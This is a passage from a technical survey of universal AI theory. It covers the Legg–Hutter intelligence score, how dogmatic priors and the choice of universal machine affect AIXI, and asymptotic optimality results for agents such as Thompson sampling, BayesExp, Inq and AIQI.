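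Hutter gave an example to show why no comparable bound exists for agents. Suppose one of N possible actions always earns a reward of 1 and the others always earn 0. An agent that does not know which action is correct can only try them one by one, and for any order it chooses, there is an environment in which the correct action comes last. With a million actions, about 20 bits are enough to specify the environment, but the agent may fail almost a million times. Hutter concluded that useful bounds for agents must depend on something besides the environment's complexity.

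### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence, which they thought should ideally be objective. Their informal idea was that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To turn this into a number, they average an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. In the version that Leike and Hutter analyse, which adds discounting and uses the slightly larger class of lower semicomputable environments, the score of a policy π is

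Υ(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ),

where V is the value from the first step. This is exactly the quantity that AIXI maximises. AIXI with mixture ξ therefore has the highest score under ξ by definition, and having the highest score is the same thing as being balanced Pareto optimal.

No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the class contains an environment that always gives full reward and another that never gives any. Leike and Hutter remark that a very low score is as hard to get as a very high one. The agent with the lowest score minimises reward as well as AIXI maximises it, and replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns either agent into the other.

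AIXI is not computable, but computable policies can come as close to its score as one likes. A policy can look up AIXI's actions in a table for the first k steps and then do anything. With geometric discounting at 0.99, a table for 459 steps brings the score to within 0.01 of AIXI's. Even with only two possible percepts, the table would need about 10^138 entries, so the result matters only in theory.

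### How the choice of machine changes the score

By the mixing lemma, we can build a universal mixture that gives weight 0.999 to the trap environment in which α leads to heaven and β to hell, and the remaining 0.001 to an ordinary universal mixture. Under this new mixture, a policy that starts with α scores more than 0.999, and one that starts with β scores less than 0.001. An agent's later actions can change its score by at most 0.001. This score hardly measures intelligence, even though it satisfies the formal definition.

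The same construction can give any given AIXI a Legg–Hutter score near zero. In the constructed environment, the action that AIXI takes first leads to hell, and every other action leads to heaven. If this environment has a weight of 1 − ε, AIXI scores at most ε, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε (Corollary 14). With ε = 0.001, this adds about 10 bits to the description of every other environment.

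One can also keep the score fixed and change AIXI's prior. Some computable policy scores close to the minimum, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate it closely enough to score almost as badly (Corollary 13). Conversely, for any computable policy, such as Leike and Hutter's example, "do nothing", and any ε > 0, there is a universal mixture under which the policy scores within ε of the maximum (Corollary 15). The proof again uses a dogmatic prior to make AIXI imitate the policy closely. AIXI has the highest score under its own mixture, so the policy must score nearly as high.

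This result alone shows only that doing nothing can score almost as well as any other policy, and the highest score might itself be low. But doing nothing gets a score close to 1 under a simpler mixture, which puts weight 1 − ε on an environment that gives full reward until the agent acts and zero reward forever after. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the indifference prior gives every policy the same score.

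Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that none of its known optimality properties is both nontrivial and independent of the machine. For a fixed machine, the Legg–Hutter score is a precise mathematical quantity. But two people who fix different machines can rank the same agents in opposite orders, and the definition provides no way to choose between their rankings.

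Hutter had earlier suggested that one could regard AIXI as optimal by construction. Statisticians do the same in bandit problems when they assume a uniform prior over each arm's unknown chance of a reward and call the policy that maximises expected reward under that prior optimal. This is a fair defence of Bayes optimality as a standard. But the uniform prior over the numbers from 0 to 1 is a single distribution, whereas the prior 2^(−K(ν)) changes with the universal machine used to define K.

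### The score in recent work

Two recent works discuss the score without removing its dependence on the machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to the quality of decisions across many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, to justify the formula. Leike and Hutter show that simplicity depends on the machine, but the 2025 paper's objection is more basic because it does not accept simplicity as a reason for the weights at all.

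*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Legg and Hutter, still uses the score as its formal measure of machine intelligence, with AIXI as the upper limit. It explains that AIXI does not get the most reward in every environment, but that no agent has a higher expected reward *under this prior*. It also says that the prior is not arbitrary, because it follows from first principles. Those principles may justify giving simpler environments more weight, but they do not determine which universal Turing machine to use.

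Genewein and colleagues write that the choice of universal machine is "often considered irrelevant" in the limit, because universal machines can simulate one another, but that it may matter in practice. They also mention choosing a different machine as a mild way to make the score reflect the worlds people care about. Their overview of the theory does not mention the 2015 corollaries, which contradict the simulation argument. That argument works for prediction, but about 10 bits are enough to move an AIXI from the top of the scale to the bottom. Later experience cannot raise its score, because the score counts reward from the first step.

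## Can a better prior, or more data, restore the Bayesian guarantee?

Enough experience largely corrects a poor prior in a predictor, but in an agent it corrects only beliefs about the course of action the agent actually follows. The agent's mistaken beliefs about every other course can last forever, so how well it does depends on the choice of prior. A designer could replace the dogmatic prior with a more sensible one, but nobody has yet found a principled way to choose it.

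### Why a predictor recovers from a bad prior

The invariance theorem concerns any two universal machines U and U′. It provides a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_U′(x) + c.

The constant is the length of the compiler from U′ to U. *Law without law* (2017) notes that this length does not depend on x, and that a similar inequality holds for the probabilities that the machines assign to strings. Theorists take these inequalities as a reason to fix an arbitrary universal machine and define everything relative to it.

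The theorem helps a predictor because of how prediction errors add up. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, measures errors by *log loss*, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that then appeared. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a probability of 1/1000 costs about ten. The mixture ξ is a sum that includes the term w(ν)·ν, so ξ(x) ≥ w(ν)·ν(x) for every sequence x. Taking logarithms gives

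total loss of ξ ≤ total loss of ν + log₂(1/w(ν)).

This bound holds on every sequence, and the extra term does not grow with time. So a predictor that puts 99.9 per cent of its initial weight on a false environment and the rest on an ordinary universal mixture loses at most about ten bits more in total than the mixture alone.

Hutter's bound on squared error also limits how often a predictor can be badly wrong. The expected number of steps at which ξ's probability for a symbol is off by more than ε is at most ln(1/w(μ))/ε². For an environment with a 20-bit program and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,400 steps. Dividing the environment's weight by 20, as the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1 does, raises the limit to about 1,700.

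This derivation depends on the predictor seeing the next symbol whatever it guessed. It compares two predictors on the same sequence, which is fair because their guesses don't change the sequence. But two agents that act differently get different percepts. If an agent would have earned more by acting otherwise, it never sees the history in which it did so, and no inequality about the history it did see can supply that missing information.

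Even for prediction, the theorem is weaker than people sometimes claim. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of a sequence that has so far been all zeros. On a natural machine, the simplest continuation is more zeros. On what he calls a "gruesome" machine, a run of zeros followed by ones has the shorter program, so the method predicts a switch. Sterkenburg explains how this fits with invariance. The average complexity per symbol comes out the same on two machines if we fix the machines and then let the data grow, but if we fix the data and then choose the machines, the complexities can differ by any amount.

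### What an agent learns about its own policy

The standard answer to this problem, which Neth calls the *convergence reply*, is that different universal priors lead to different predictions at first, but the differences disappear as data accumulate. The reply rests on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, often described as a result about the *merging of opinions*. Suppose that one probability distribution over infinite sequences describes the truth, another describes someone's beliefs, and the beliefs give positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive. Then, with probability 1, the largest disagreement between the two distributions about any future event goes to zero as the observed sequence grows. A mixture that gives the true distribution positive weight always meets the condition, because it gives every event at least that weight times the event's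 true probability.

The theorem also applies to an agent, provided that we hold its policy fixed. A policy π and an environment ν together determine a probability distribution over histories. The agent's beliefs about the histories that π will produce are a mixture of such distributions, and the true one is in the mixture with weight w(μ). As the agent follows π, its forecasts of the whole future under π therefore merge with the truth. A value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so it can be wrong by no more than the largest disagreement about events. Hence

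V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0 with probability 1,

where h is the history that π produces in μ. This is *on-policy convergence*, which Leike and Hutter state for AIXI's own policy.

The result does not cover the value of any policy that departs from π. Take the earlier agent whose dogmatic prior (ε = 0.1) keeps it on action 0 of the two-armed bandit. After a million steps, the agent values its own policy at very close to the correct value of 1/3, but it still values switching to action 1 at no more than 0.091, although the true value is 0.667. The environment in which switching leads to hell is false, but it predicts the results of action 0 correctly, which is all that merging requires.

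On-policy convergence corrects an agent's overestimates of the policy it is following, so the errors that survive are all underestimates of the alternatives. An agent that overrates an action will take it, see what follows and revise its estimate. If it underrates the action, it will avoid it and never discover the mistake.

The convergence reply also assumes that people with different priors see the same data. Two AIXIs with different priors may act differently from the first step and so see different histories. Even if they shared one history, the theorem would show only that they come to agree about what follows if they keep acting as before.

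### The search for a natural universal machine

If experience cannot correct a bad prior, limiting compiler length is not a reliable way to rule it out in advance, because the result depends on the choice of reference machine. A dogmatic machine passes the test perfectly if it is chosen as the reference.

Agreeing on a reference machine would not be enough either, because a small bias in the prior can stop an agent from exploring. In the bandit, suppose the prior gives half its weight to the environment ρ, where leaving action 0 leads to hell, and the other half to an ordinary mixture ξ. This halves the weight of every other environment, a change of only one bit. As long as the agent keeps choosing action 0, the two halves stay equal, so it will switch only if ξ puts the value of switching above 2/3. Action 1 is worth exactly 2/3, so the agent would see no gain in switching even if ξ estimated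 that value perfectly. A limit on compiler length restricts how much weight a designer can move, but it doesn't prevent that weight from going to environments that punish exploration.

Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to avoid choosing a reference machine, reasoning that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate. A computer that reads coin flips as its program will, with some probability, emulate a second computer, which then reads more flips and may emulate a third, and so on. If each computer had a fixed long-run share of the time in this random process, those shares would be natural weights for averaging over all universal machines.

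A toy case with two computers shows the appeal of this approach. Suppose that the good computer needs a 100-bit program to emulate the bad one, while the bad one needs only 5 bits to emulate the good one. The process then moves from good to bad with probability 2^(−100) and back with probability 2^(−5), so the bad computer's long-run share is about 2^(−95). But Müller proved that the process has no stationary distribution on the set of all computers. He found that restricting it to a subclass might remove some of the machine-dependence in some situations, but this requires someone to choose the subclass.

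Another proposal is a *symmetric* universal prior, under which an agent that acts at random gets a Legg–Hutter score of exactly 1/2. Leike and Hutter mention this idea and credit it to Shane Legg and Joel Veness. One can build such a prior by giving each environment the same weight as a twin in which every reward r becomes 1 − r, so that hell, where the reward is always 0, has the same weight as heaven, where it is always 1.

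This does weaken the dogmatic prior. Suppose most of the weight is on ρ and its twin, and ξ is symmetric. An agent that always chooses action 0 then gets no evidence about which of the two it is in. To the agent, deviating seems equally likely to lead to heaven or hell. Deviating is therefore worth about 1/2, so the agent will abandon a policy that earns only 1/3.

However, a small change to the construction makes the prior dogmatic again. Let the new ρ give a reward one time in three, as the real bandit does, for as long as the agent chooses action 0, and let any deviation lead to hell. Its twin gives a reward two times in three on action 0, and any deviation leads to heaven. A patient agent will choose action 0 for a few dozen steps to find out which of these it is in, since the answer is valuable and waiting loses little reward. In the real bandit, the rewards will usually favor ρ over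 its twin, so the agent stays with action 0 for good unless early luck misleads it into deviating. Symmetry between high and low rewards therefore protects an agent only until its experience favors one environment over its twin. Requiring symmetry between actions as well would lead to something like the indifference prior, under which every policy is optimal.

### Starting with a large body of data

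Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept that the choice of machine can determine the prediction after a short sequence. They propose putting prior knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the data. This makes the sequence long from the start, so the choice of machine mostly doesn't affect predictions. As a practical version, Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it.

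Bayes' rule changes the relative weight of two environments only if they gave the data different probabilities. An agent can learn a great deal about how the world works from a library of text and video received as percepts. But the library does not change the relative weight of two environments that give it the same probability and differ only in what happens when *this* agent deviates from its policy. Whether the agent deviates then depends on the prior weight of the more threatening environment.

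A record of actions and their results is far more useful. If an agent with the dogmatic prior starts with a log of 1,000 bandit steps in which somebody chose between the two actions at random, the log contains many positive rewards after deviations, and a single one rules out ρ. But somebody must already have tried the actions that the prior deters the agent from trying.

No finite log protects against every prior. One can write an environment that behaves like ξ for the first 1,000 steps, whatever the actions, and sends the agent to hell for any deviation after that. By the mixing lemma, some universal prior gives this environment a weight of 99.9 per cent, and a 1,000-step log provides no evidence against it. As with prediction, data overcome the bias of a prior fixed beforehand, but one can always choose a prior afterwards that is still biased given those data. A predictor with such a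 prior would see the relevant evidence at step 1,001 and recover, whereas the agent would avoid that evidence because getting it requires deviating.

In practice, people are unlikely to choose a machine specifically to defeat a particular interaction log, so a broad log combined with a prior chosen in good faith should correct much of the prior's error. This seems the most promising repair, but the case for it rests on a judgement about which priors are likely, and no theorem covers all universal priors.

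### What remains of Bayes optimality

A defender of AIXI can point out that the bad priors are contrived, and that no known result shows that an ordinary programming language would make AIXI dogmatic. They can also argue that a sensible agent should refuse to take a risk that looks ruinous.

Contrived priors cause the most extreme failures, but ordinary priors can cause milder ones. Suppose that an agent with geometric discounting at 0.9 can choose between an arm that it knows gives a reward half the time and an unknown arm, for which it has a uniform prior over the chance of a reward. The unknown arm actually gives a reward two times in three. There is a one in nine chance that the agent's first two tries of this arm both fail. The agent then expects a reward from it only a quarter of the time. By trying it again, the agent would expect to lose a quarter of a reward on a step that carries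 a tenth of the remaining weight, a discounted loss of 0.025. Even if that one try revealed the arm's exact chance of a reward, the expected gain on later steps would be only about 0.014. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore switches to the known arm, which is worse, and never tries the other one again.

This example has no hells, and nobody tampered with the prior. Leike and Hutter trace the general problem to discounting, which forces the agent to start collecting reward before it knows much. The agent therefore relies on its prior and explores too little to correct the prior's biases.

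Yet the agent in this example made no mistake. Giving up after two failures is the best choice when averaged over all the chances of success that the unknown arm might have had. The strongest point in favour of Bayes optimality is that someone who has to act now, with these beliefs, can't do better than to maximise expected reward under them. Under a rival standard that required persistence, the agent would have to act against its own estimate of the odds.

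The defender can add that every method of learning needs some prior. Sterkenburg describes this as the established view among Bayesian philosophers and a basic lesson of machine learning, where every learner makes assumptions that help it in some circumstances and hurt it in others. He argues that Solomonoff's theory is not the exception it was supposed to be, using a diagonal argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, we can construct a computable sequence by calculating the predictor's probabilities at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor never learns this sequence, so a universal predictor cannot be computable.

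The invariance results for prediction hold for ideal predictors that nobody can run, and Neth shows that computable approximations to them need not converge on the same predictions. He concludes that a defender of Solomonoff's theory must give up either universal convergence or any hope of guiding real reasoners. Sterkenburg adds the stronger point that *any* computable predictor counts as an approximation to the ideal, given a suitable choice of machine and computing limits. Leike and Hutter have a similar result for agents, which is that for any computable policy, some AIXI will closely imitate it. The prior's influence is therefore a problem for real predictors as well as agents, though a predictor at least keeps receiving the evidence that could expose a bad assumption.

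Sterkenburg also attributes the universal mixture's success in prediction to dominance, meaning that ξ gives every environment in the class some positive weight, and he doubts that the preference for simplicity adds anything. Every universal prior has dominance, including the dogmatic ones, so they all predict well eventually. Dominance is not enough for an agent, because the exact weights determine whether the agent ever explores. The theory of prediction doesn't show how to choose those weights, because its guarantees don't require them to be right.

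Genewein and colleagues, who state AIXI's guarantee relative to the universal prior, write that AIXI solves exploration implicitly, since it explores where it expects the information to be useful and stops once it is sufficiently certain about the environment. This accurately describes Bayes optimality, but an agent can get its certainty from the prior as easily as from evidence. A dogmatic agent has almost all of its certainty before its first step.

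Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory. Its defenders also accept that Bayes optimality is relative to a prior, but the two sides disagree about how much this matters. Bayes optimality is a good answer to the question of how an agent should act on the beliefs it has, and the choice of universal machine is no objection to it there. But if a designer wants to know how well the agent will do in the actual world, the guarantee is only as informative as the prior is trustworthy, and the reasons for trusting a prior have to come from knowledge of that world. Sterkenburg advises people who build learning systems to stop trying to approximate universality and think hard about their method's biases. For an agent, the biases that most need scrutiny are its expectations about actions it has never taken, since its own experience may never correct them.

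## Can any agent become optimal in every computable environment in the long run?

The definition of asymptotic optimality does not involve a prior, so an agent that achieved it would no longer depend on the choice of universal machine in the long run. Hutter once conjectured that AIXI achieves the weak form in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) recount in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. His theorem covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, so AIXI fails even with a sensible prior. Some other agents succeed because they explore more than a Bayes-optimal agent does. What they can achieve depends on how far ahead they look and on whether they act at random.

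### Why a Bayesian agent stops exploring

Orseau's key idea was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. As in the earlier choice between a known arm and an unknown one, this can happen without a dogmatic prior. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky action gives 0 before some unknown step n and 1 from then on. The agent discounts geometrically at 0.9. It assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action always giving 0, and probability 1/(2n(n + 1)) to its rewards starting at step n. The probabilities for each n (1/4, 1/12, 1/24 and so on) add up to the other half.

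If the agent tries the risky action at the first step, it gets full reward forever with probability 1/4. Otherwise it gets nothing for one step and can then return to the safe action, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Trying the risky action is therefore worth at least 1/4 + 3/4 × 0.45 = 0.5875. Never trying it is worth only 0.5, so the agent will experiment early on.

Suppose the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets no reward. This rules out the possibility that the rewards start at or before step 100, and by Bayes' rule the chance that the action will ever give a reward is now 1/102. Another try is worth at most 1/102 × 1 + 101/102 × 0.45, or about 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 from the safe action. The safe action provides no evidence about the risky one, so the chance stays at 1/102 and the agent never tries the risky action again. In this example, any failure at step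 10 or later stops the agent from trying again, so it makes at most ten failed tries in total.

If the risky action starts giving a reward of 1 at step 1,000,000, the agent still gets only 0.5 per step. The gap is then 0.5 at every step, so the average gap tends to 0.5 and the agent fails even the weak criterion. Different weights on later starting times could delay this failure but not prevent it. Trying the risky action is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 1/11, and the weight on starting times after step n must shrink towards zero as n grows because the weights have a finite sum.

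### What Lattimore and Hutter ruled out

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent could be asymptotically optimal. For simplicity, they considered only deterministic computable environments. They also defined a policy as a rule that always gives the same action after the same history, which turned out to be very important.

They first proved that no such policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, for any computable discount function. In an environment where the action *up* always gives a reward of 1/2 and the only other action, *down*, always gives 0, a strongly optimal policy must choose up nearly all the time. After some step T, it can never again choose down for a run of steps that carries a quarter of the remaining discount weight, because its value at the start of that run would be at most 3/8, while the optimal value is 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, a run of three steps carries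 that much weight.

We can now change the environment after step T so that a run of this length unlocks a reward of 1 for every later choice of down. The policy never makes such a run, so its observations and rewards stay the same and it still gets at most 1/2. A policy that switched to down permanently would get at least 3/4, so the gap stays at 1/4 or more forever.

Second, no computable policy has even weak asymptotic optimality. Given a program for the policy, one can write an environment that runs the program, gives reward 0 for the action it chooses and gives reward 1 for any other action. The policy never receives any reward, although full reward is always available. Lattimore and Hutter did not think this ruled out useful agents, because the environment is about as complex as the policy and the world is not usually so hostile. They made an exception for an environment that is itself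 a learning agent, because each agent might need to be more complex than the other. For smaller classes, such as deterministic finite-state environments with rational rewards, they found that a program with access to random numbers is enough for weak asymptotic optimality.

The third result is that no policy, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal when the discount weights are 1/(k(k + 1)). An agent with these weights is far-sighted because its horizon grows in proportion to its age. The weight remaining at step t is 1/t, and half of it lies at step 2t or later.

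To see why, suppose now that down gives a reward of 1/4 instead of 0, and that choosing down from some step t to step 2t might unlock full reward. Such a test takes as many steps as the agent has already taken. If the agent keeps running these tests, they never become a negligible share of its steps, so its average gap cannot go to zero. If it stops after some step T, then in some environment one more test would have unlocked full reward, and the gap there stays at 1/8 or more. Lattimore and Hutter expected the same for any computable discount function whose horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age.

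### Exploring in bursts

Under geometric discounting, which gives the agent a constant horizon, Lattimore and Hutter constructed a policy that has weak asymptotic optimality. The agent works through a list of all deterministic computable environments and uses the first one that agrees with everything it has seen. It normally takes the best action for that environment, but at each step t, with probability 1/t, it starts exploring and chooses its actions at random for about log t steps.

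The agent changes its model only finitely often, because it never returns to an environment that the data have contradicted and never moves past the true one. Its final model could still be wrong about actions that the agent doesn't take. Suppose that acting on this model left a substantial average gap. Bursts would then begin infinitely often at moments when the best course of action would expose the model's error. If that course takes h steps, the coin tosses match it with probability 1/2^h in each such burst, so with probability 1 some burst follows it exactly. The resulting data would contradict the model and force the agent to change it, which is impossible if the model is final.

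The agent also spends a vanishing share of its time exploring. In its first million steps, it starts about 14 bursts of exploration on average, each of at most about 20 steps, so it explores for fewer than 300 steps. The bursts must keep getting longer because the agent doesn't know how long a useful experiment takes. Lattimore and Hutter expected the method to extend to horizons that grow more slowly than the logarithm of the agent's age.

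Lattimore and Hutter note that this agent doesn't need random numbers, because a fixed sequence that passes every computable test of randomness can replace its coin tosses. A deterministic policy can therefore satisfy the weak criterion, though not the strong one. Neither the random nor the deterministic version of the agent is computable, because no program can find the first environment on the list that fits the data.

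### Thompson sampling and BayesExp

Two later agents extend weak asymptotic optimality, or something close to it, to stochastic environments. A single surprising percept usually can't rule out a stochastic environment, so the agent has to weigh the candidate environments instead of eliminating them. Both agents keep AIXI's mixture ξ but do not always take the action that is best under it.

*Thompson sampling* is a method from the 1930s for bandit problems. The agent draws one environment at random, each with probability equal to its current weight, and acts as if it were the true one for about one effective horizon before drawing again. In the example of the risky action, a Bayes-optimal agent that failed at step 100 decides that a chance of 1/102 is too small to justify another try. A Thompson sampling agent with the same beliefs will sooner or later draw an environment in which the risky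 action already pays and try it again, because the chance of drawing such an environment approaches 1/102 and stays there until the next try.

In their review of these agents, Cohen and colleagues explain why such tests become rare. The weight of the true environment does not go to zero, so the agent draws it infinitely often and learns very well what happens under the best policy. Environments that predict this incorrectly lose their weight. An environment that incorrectly predicts better results from another policy keeps its weight only until the agent draws it and tests that prediction.

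Sources disagree about which guarantee this agent has. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, call it weakly asymptotically optimal, while Catt calls it asymptotically optimal in mean. The original 2016 paper by Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proves asymptotic optimality in mean, which does not by itself imply weak asymptotic optimality.

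Thompson sampling does not satisfy the strong criterion. When the agent draws a wrong environment, it spends a whole effective horizon following the policy that is optimal in that environment. The agent's value drops at the start of each such period, and these drops never entirely stop.

*BayesExp*, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced in 2014 and Leike later revised, explores only when it expects to learn enough. The measure of learning is *information gain*. If w(ν|h) is the weight of environment ν after history h, and the agent then sees a further stretch of history h′, its gain is

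Σ w(ν|hh′) · log₂( w(ν|hh′) / w(ν|h) ).

This sum is zero if the weights do not change. If the new percepts rule out environments with half the total weight and the remaining weights all double, the gain is one bit. BayesExp calculates the expected information gain from the most informative policy over one effective horizon. If this gain exceeds a threshold, BayesExp follows that policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise, it acts as AIXI would. The threshold falls towards zero over time.

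In the same example, after the failure at step 100, the expected gain from another try rises to about 0.08 bits. It stays there while the agent plays safe, because the agent learns nothing new. Once the threshold drops below this level, the agent tries again.

BayesExp's exploration dies out because the agent has only a finite amount to learn. Its total expected information gain cannot exceed the *entropy* of the prior, Σ w(ν) log₂(1/w(ν)), which measures its initial uncertainty. If the entropy is 20 bits, the agent can expect at most 2,000 bursts of exploration with an expected gain of at least 0.01 bits each. As the threshold falls, bursts with smaller expected gains qualify too, but they take up a shrinking share of the agent's time. The rest of the time, the agent has nearly accurate beliefs about what any course of action would lead to, including those it is not following.

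### How random exploration attains strong optimality

In 2015, Leike and Hutter's table of optimality notions listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, based on the 2011 theorem. But that theorem covers only deterministic policies. Its proof depends on finding a step T after which the policy certainly never takes the action "down" many times in a row. If a policy chooses its actions at random, the chance of such a run can keep shrinking without the runs ever stopping for good, so there may be no such T.

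This loophole is harder to exploit than it looks. The agent in the earlier bandit, which explored at random with probability 1/t at step t, never stops exploring. But its chance of taking three exploratory actions in a row is about 1/t³, and these chances have a finite sum. With probability 1, the agent therefore makes only finitely many such runs, so it can miss a reward that takes three steps to unlock. Committing to a whole run in advance would fix this, but the agent's value would then drop at the start of every run, as in Thompson sampling.

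A fixed schedule also fails when opportunities are rare. Cohen and colleagues point out in their review that an agent exploring with probability 1/t may never learn about something it can observe only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. From step 1,024 onwards, the chances of exploring at these steps add up to about 0.002. A schedule that reduces exploration more slowly would fail when opportunities are rarer still.

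The 2019 paper by Cohen, Catt and Hutter solves both problems with an agent called *Inq*, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m. An m-step expedition is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain. At each step, Inq may begin such an expedition or take the next action of one that it could have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier. It does so with probability

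ρ = min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · (expected information gain) },

where η is a constant and the gain is the one expected when the expedition began. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The first term in the formula ensures that the probabilities for all the expeditions add up to at most 1.

Inq chooses each action of an expedition separately and never commits to the whole expedition. To complete a three-step expedition, it has to choose the expedition's next action on three separate occasions. Each choice has a probability of at most 1/36, so the chance of completing the expedition is at most 1 in 46,656. Exploration can therefore become improbable at every step while long expeditions still happen occasionally.

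The proof that Inq is strongly optimal starts from a prior with finite entropy. Cohen and colleagues ensure this by using weights proportional to 2^(−(1+ε)K(ν)), which fall slightly faster than the usual 2^(−K(ν)). If Inq has probability ρ^m of completing an m-step expedition, and the expected information gain from the expedition is at least ρ/η, then the chance of exploring at that moment gives Inq an expected gain of at least ρ^(m+1)/η. Because the prior's entropy is finite, the total gain is finite too, so ρ must go to zero. If an expedition remained informative, ρ would stay high, and Inq would repeat the expedition until it had nothing left to learn from it.

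For ρ to reach zero, the information gain must reach zero too. The expeditions are the most informative plans of their length, so every other m-step plan must also become uninformative. The true environment μ keeps some positive weight, so if ξ and μ disagreed about the results of a plan, carrying it out would be informative. So ξ comes to predict the results of every m-step plan correctly, whether or not Inq would normally follow it.

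Inq then needs a bounded horizon, meaning that some fixed number of steps m covers all but a negligible share of the discount weight at every age. Geometric discounting satisfies this. Correct predictions over m steps are enough to find a nearly optimal action, and Inq takes that action with probability tending to 1. So its gap goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, including random ones.

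If the horizon grew, ξ would have to become accurate over longer and longer periods, but the proof shows only that it becomes accurate over each fixed period. Cohen and colleagues suspect, without much confidence, that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

Inq is not computable when it considers every computable environment, and according to Cohen and colleagues, no computable policy can have the same guarantee, even if it randomizes its actions. A slightly modified version of the hostile environment from 2011 shows why. It rewards whichever of two actions the policy is less likely to take, which limits the policy to about half of the available reward.

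For small classes of environments, a program can run an approximate version of Inq. Cohen and colleagues tested one in square grids where one cell gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 each time the agent enters it. They averaged 50 runs and let each agent plan six steps ahead. On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq did about as well as Thompson sampling and BayesExp. On a 20 × 20 grid, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues think this is because the Thompson sampling agent often samples an environment in which the reward is too far away for its planner, so it moves at random.

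This is modest evidence that seeking information works in practice. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, good exploration in a grid mostly means visiting new cells. A finite experiment also cannot show whether the gap from optimal performance disappears at every late step or only on average.

### Predicting returns instead of environments

All of these agents learn a model of their environment and use it to plan. Most practical reinforcement learning is *model-free*, meaning the agent learns directly which actions tend to lead to high reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves a long-run guarantee for a model-free agent called AIQI.

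At each step, AIQI predicts its *return* for every available action. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over the next H steps, which AIQI rounds down to one of M levels. The prediction comes from a Bayesian mixture, like ξ, but over rules for predicting returns instead of over environments. AIQI then takes the action with the highest expected return, except that with a fixed probability τ it picks an action at random.

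The agent does not know the return from an action until H steps later, so it cannot update its predictor immediately. Kim and Lee solve this by running N predictors in rotation, with N at least H. Each predictor handles every N-th step, so the return from its previous step is known by its next turn.

AIQI achieves *strong asymptotic ε-optimality*, which means that, with probability 1, its gap eventually stays below any value greater than ε. ε can be as small as desired if the other settings are chosen to suit it. With a discount of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem allows a random action at most once in 1,000 steps on average, and it requires at least 1,000 levels of return, a return horizon of 66 steps and 104 predictors. The gap does not shrink to zero, because rounding, the limited horizon and the constant exploration each add to it.

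Constant exploration makes the proof for AIQI simpler than the proof for Inq. AIQI's forecasts converge to the truth for the policy it actually follows, as AIXI's do. But AIQI's random choices can produce any sequence of actions, so a large error in its forecast for one sequence would cause at least a small error in its forecast for the policy as a whole. Once AIQI predicts its own returns accurately enough, its predictions for every alternative within the planning period must also be accurate.

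The theorem also assumes a *grain of truth*, meaning that the mixture gives positive weight to the rule that correctly predicts AIQI's returns. This assumption is stronger than Inq's, which requires only that the true environment be in its class. AIQI's returns depend on its own future actions, which depend on its predictor, so the class of rules must include one that correctly describes an agent using that same class. Kim and Lee call the assumption standard and point to a known way to meet it using *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device.

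Under the same conditions, AIQI's value in the mixture ξ eventually comes within ε of the best possible, so it also approximates Bayes optimality. If several AIQI agents interact and each has a grain of truth about the others, they converge to an ε-*Nash equilibrium*, in which none could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. Both results extend to discount weights that shrink at least as fast as geometric ones.

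AIQI does worse than AIXI when it has to learn from data that another policy produced. In Kim and Lee's example, episodes have a fixed length and the reward comes only at the end. An agent gets 1 if it takes action 1 at every step, just under 1/3 if it starts with another action, and 0 if it starts with action 1 but deviates later. Suppose the earlier policy usually deviated, so that only about one in six of the episodes it started with action 1 earned a reward of 1. AIQI then estimates that starting with action 1 is worse than starting with another action, although always taking action 1 is best. AIXI would not make this mistake, because by a theorem of Hutter's it becomes optimal from another policy's data whenever any policy can.

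Kim and Lee also apply their method to Self-AIXI, a 2023 agent that learns to predict its own actions as well as its environment. The original proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal relied on an assumption that Kim and Lee consider unjustified. They prove ε-optimality without it by adding a constant rate of random exploration.

A computable version of AIQI earned more reward than an existing approximation of AIXI for the same computing time, mainly because AIQI doesn't plan. The comparison used eight runs of each on a biased game of rock-paper-scissors, a simplified form of poker and a 4 × 4 grid. The AIXI approximation can reach optimal play with far more computing power. The experiments hardly test the theorem, since they used only 9 or 13 levels of return and fewer predictors than the proof requires. With 9 levels, the theorem's conditions hold only for an ε greater than 1, and every policy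 is ε-optimal when ε is that large.

### No bound on the time taken

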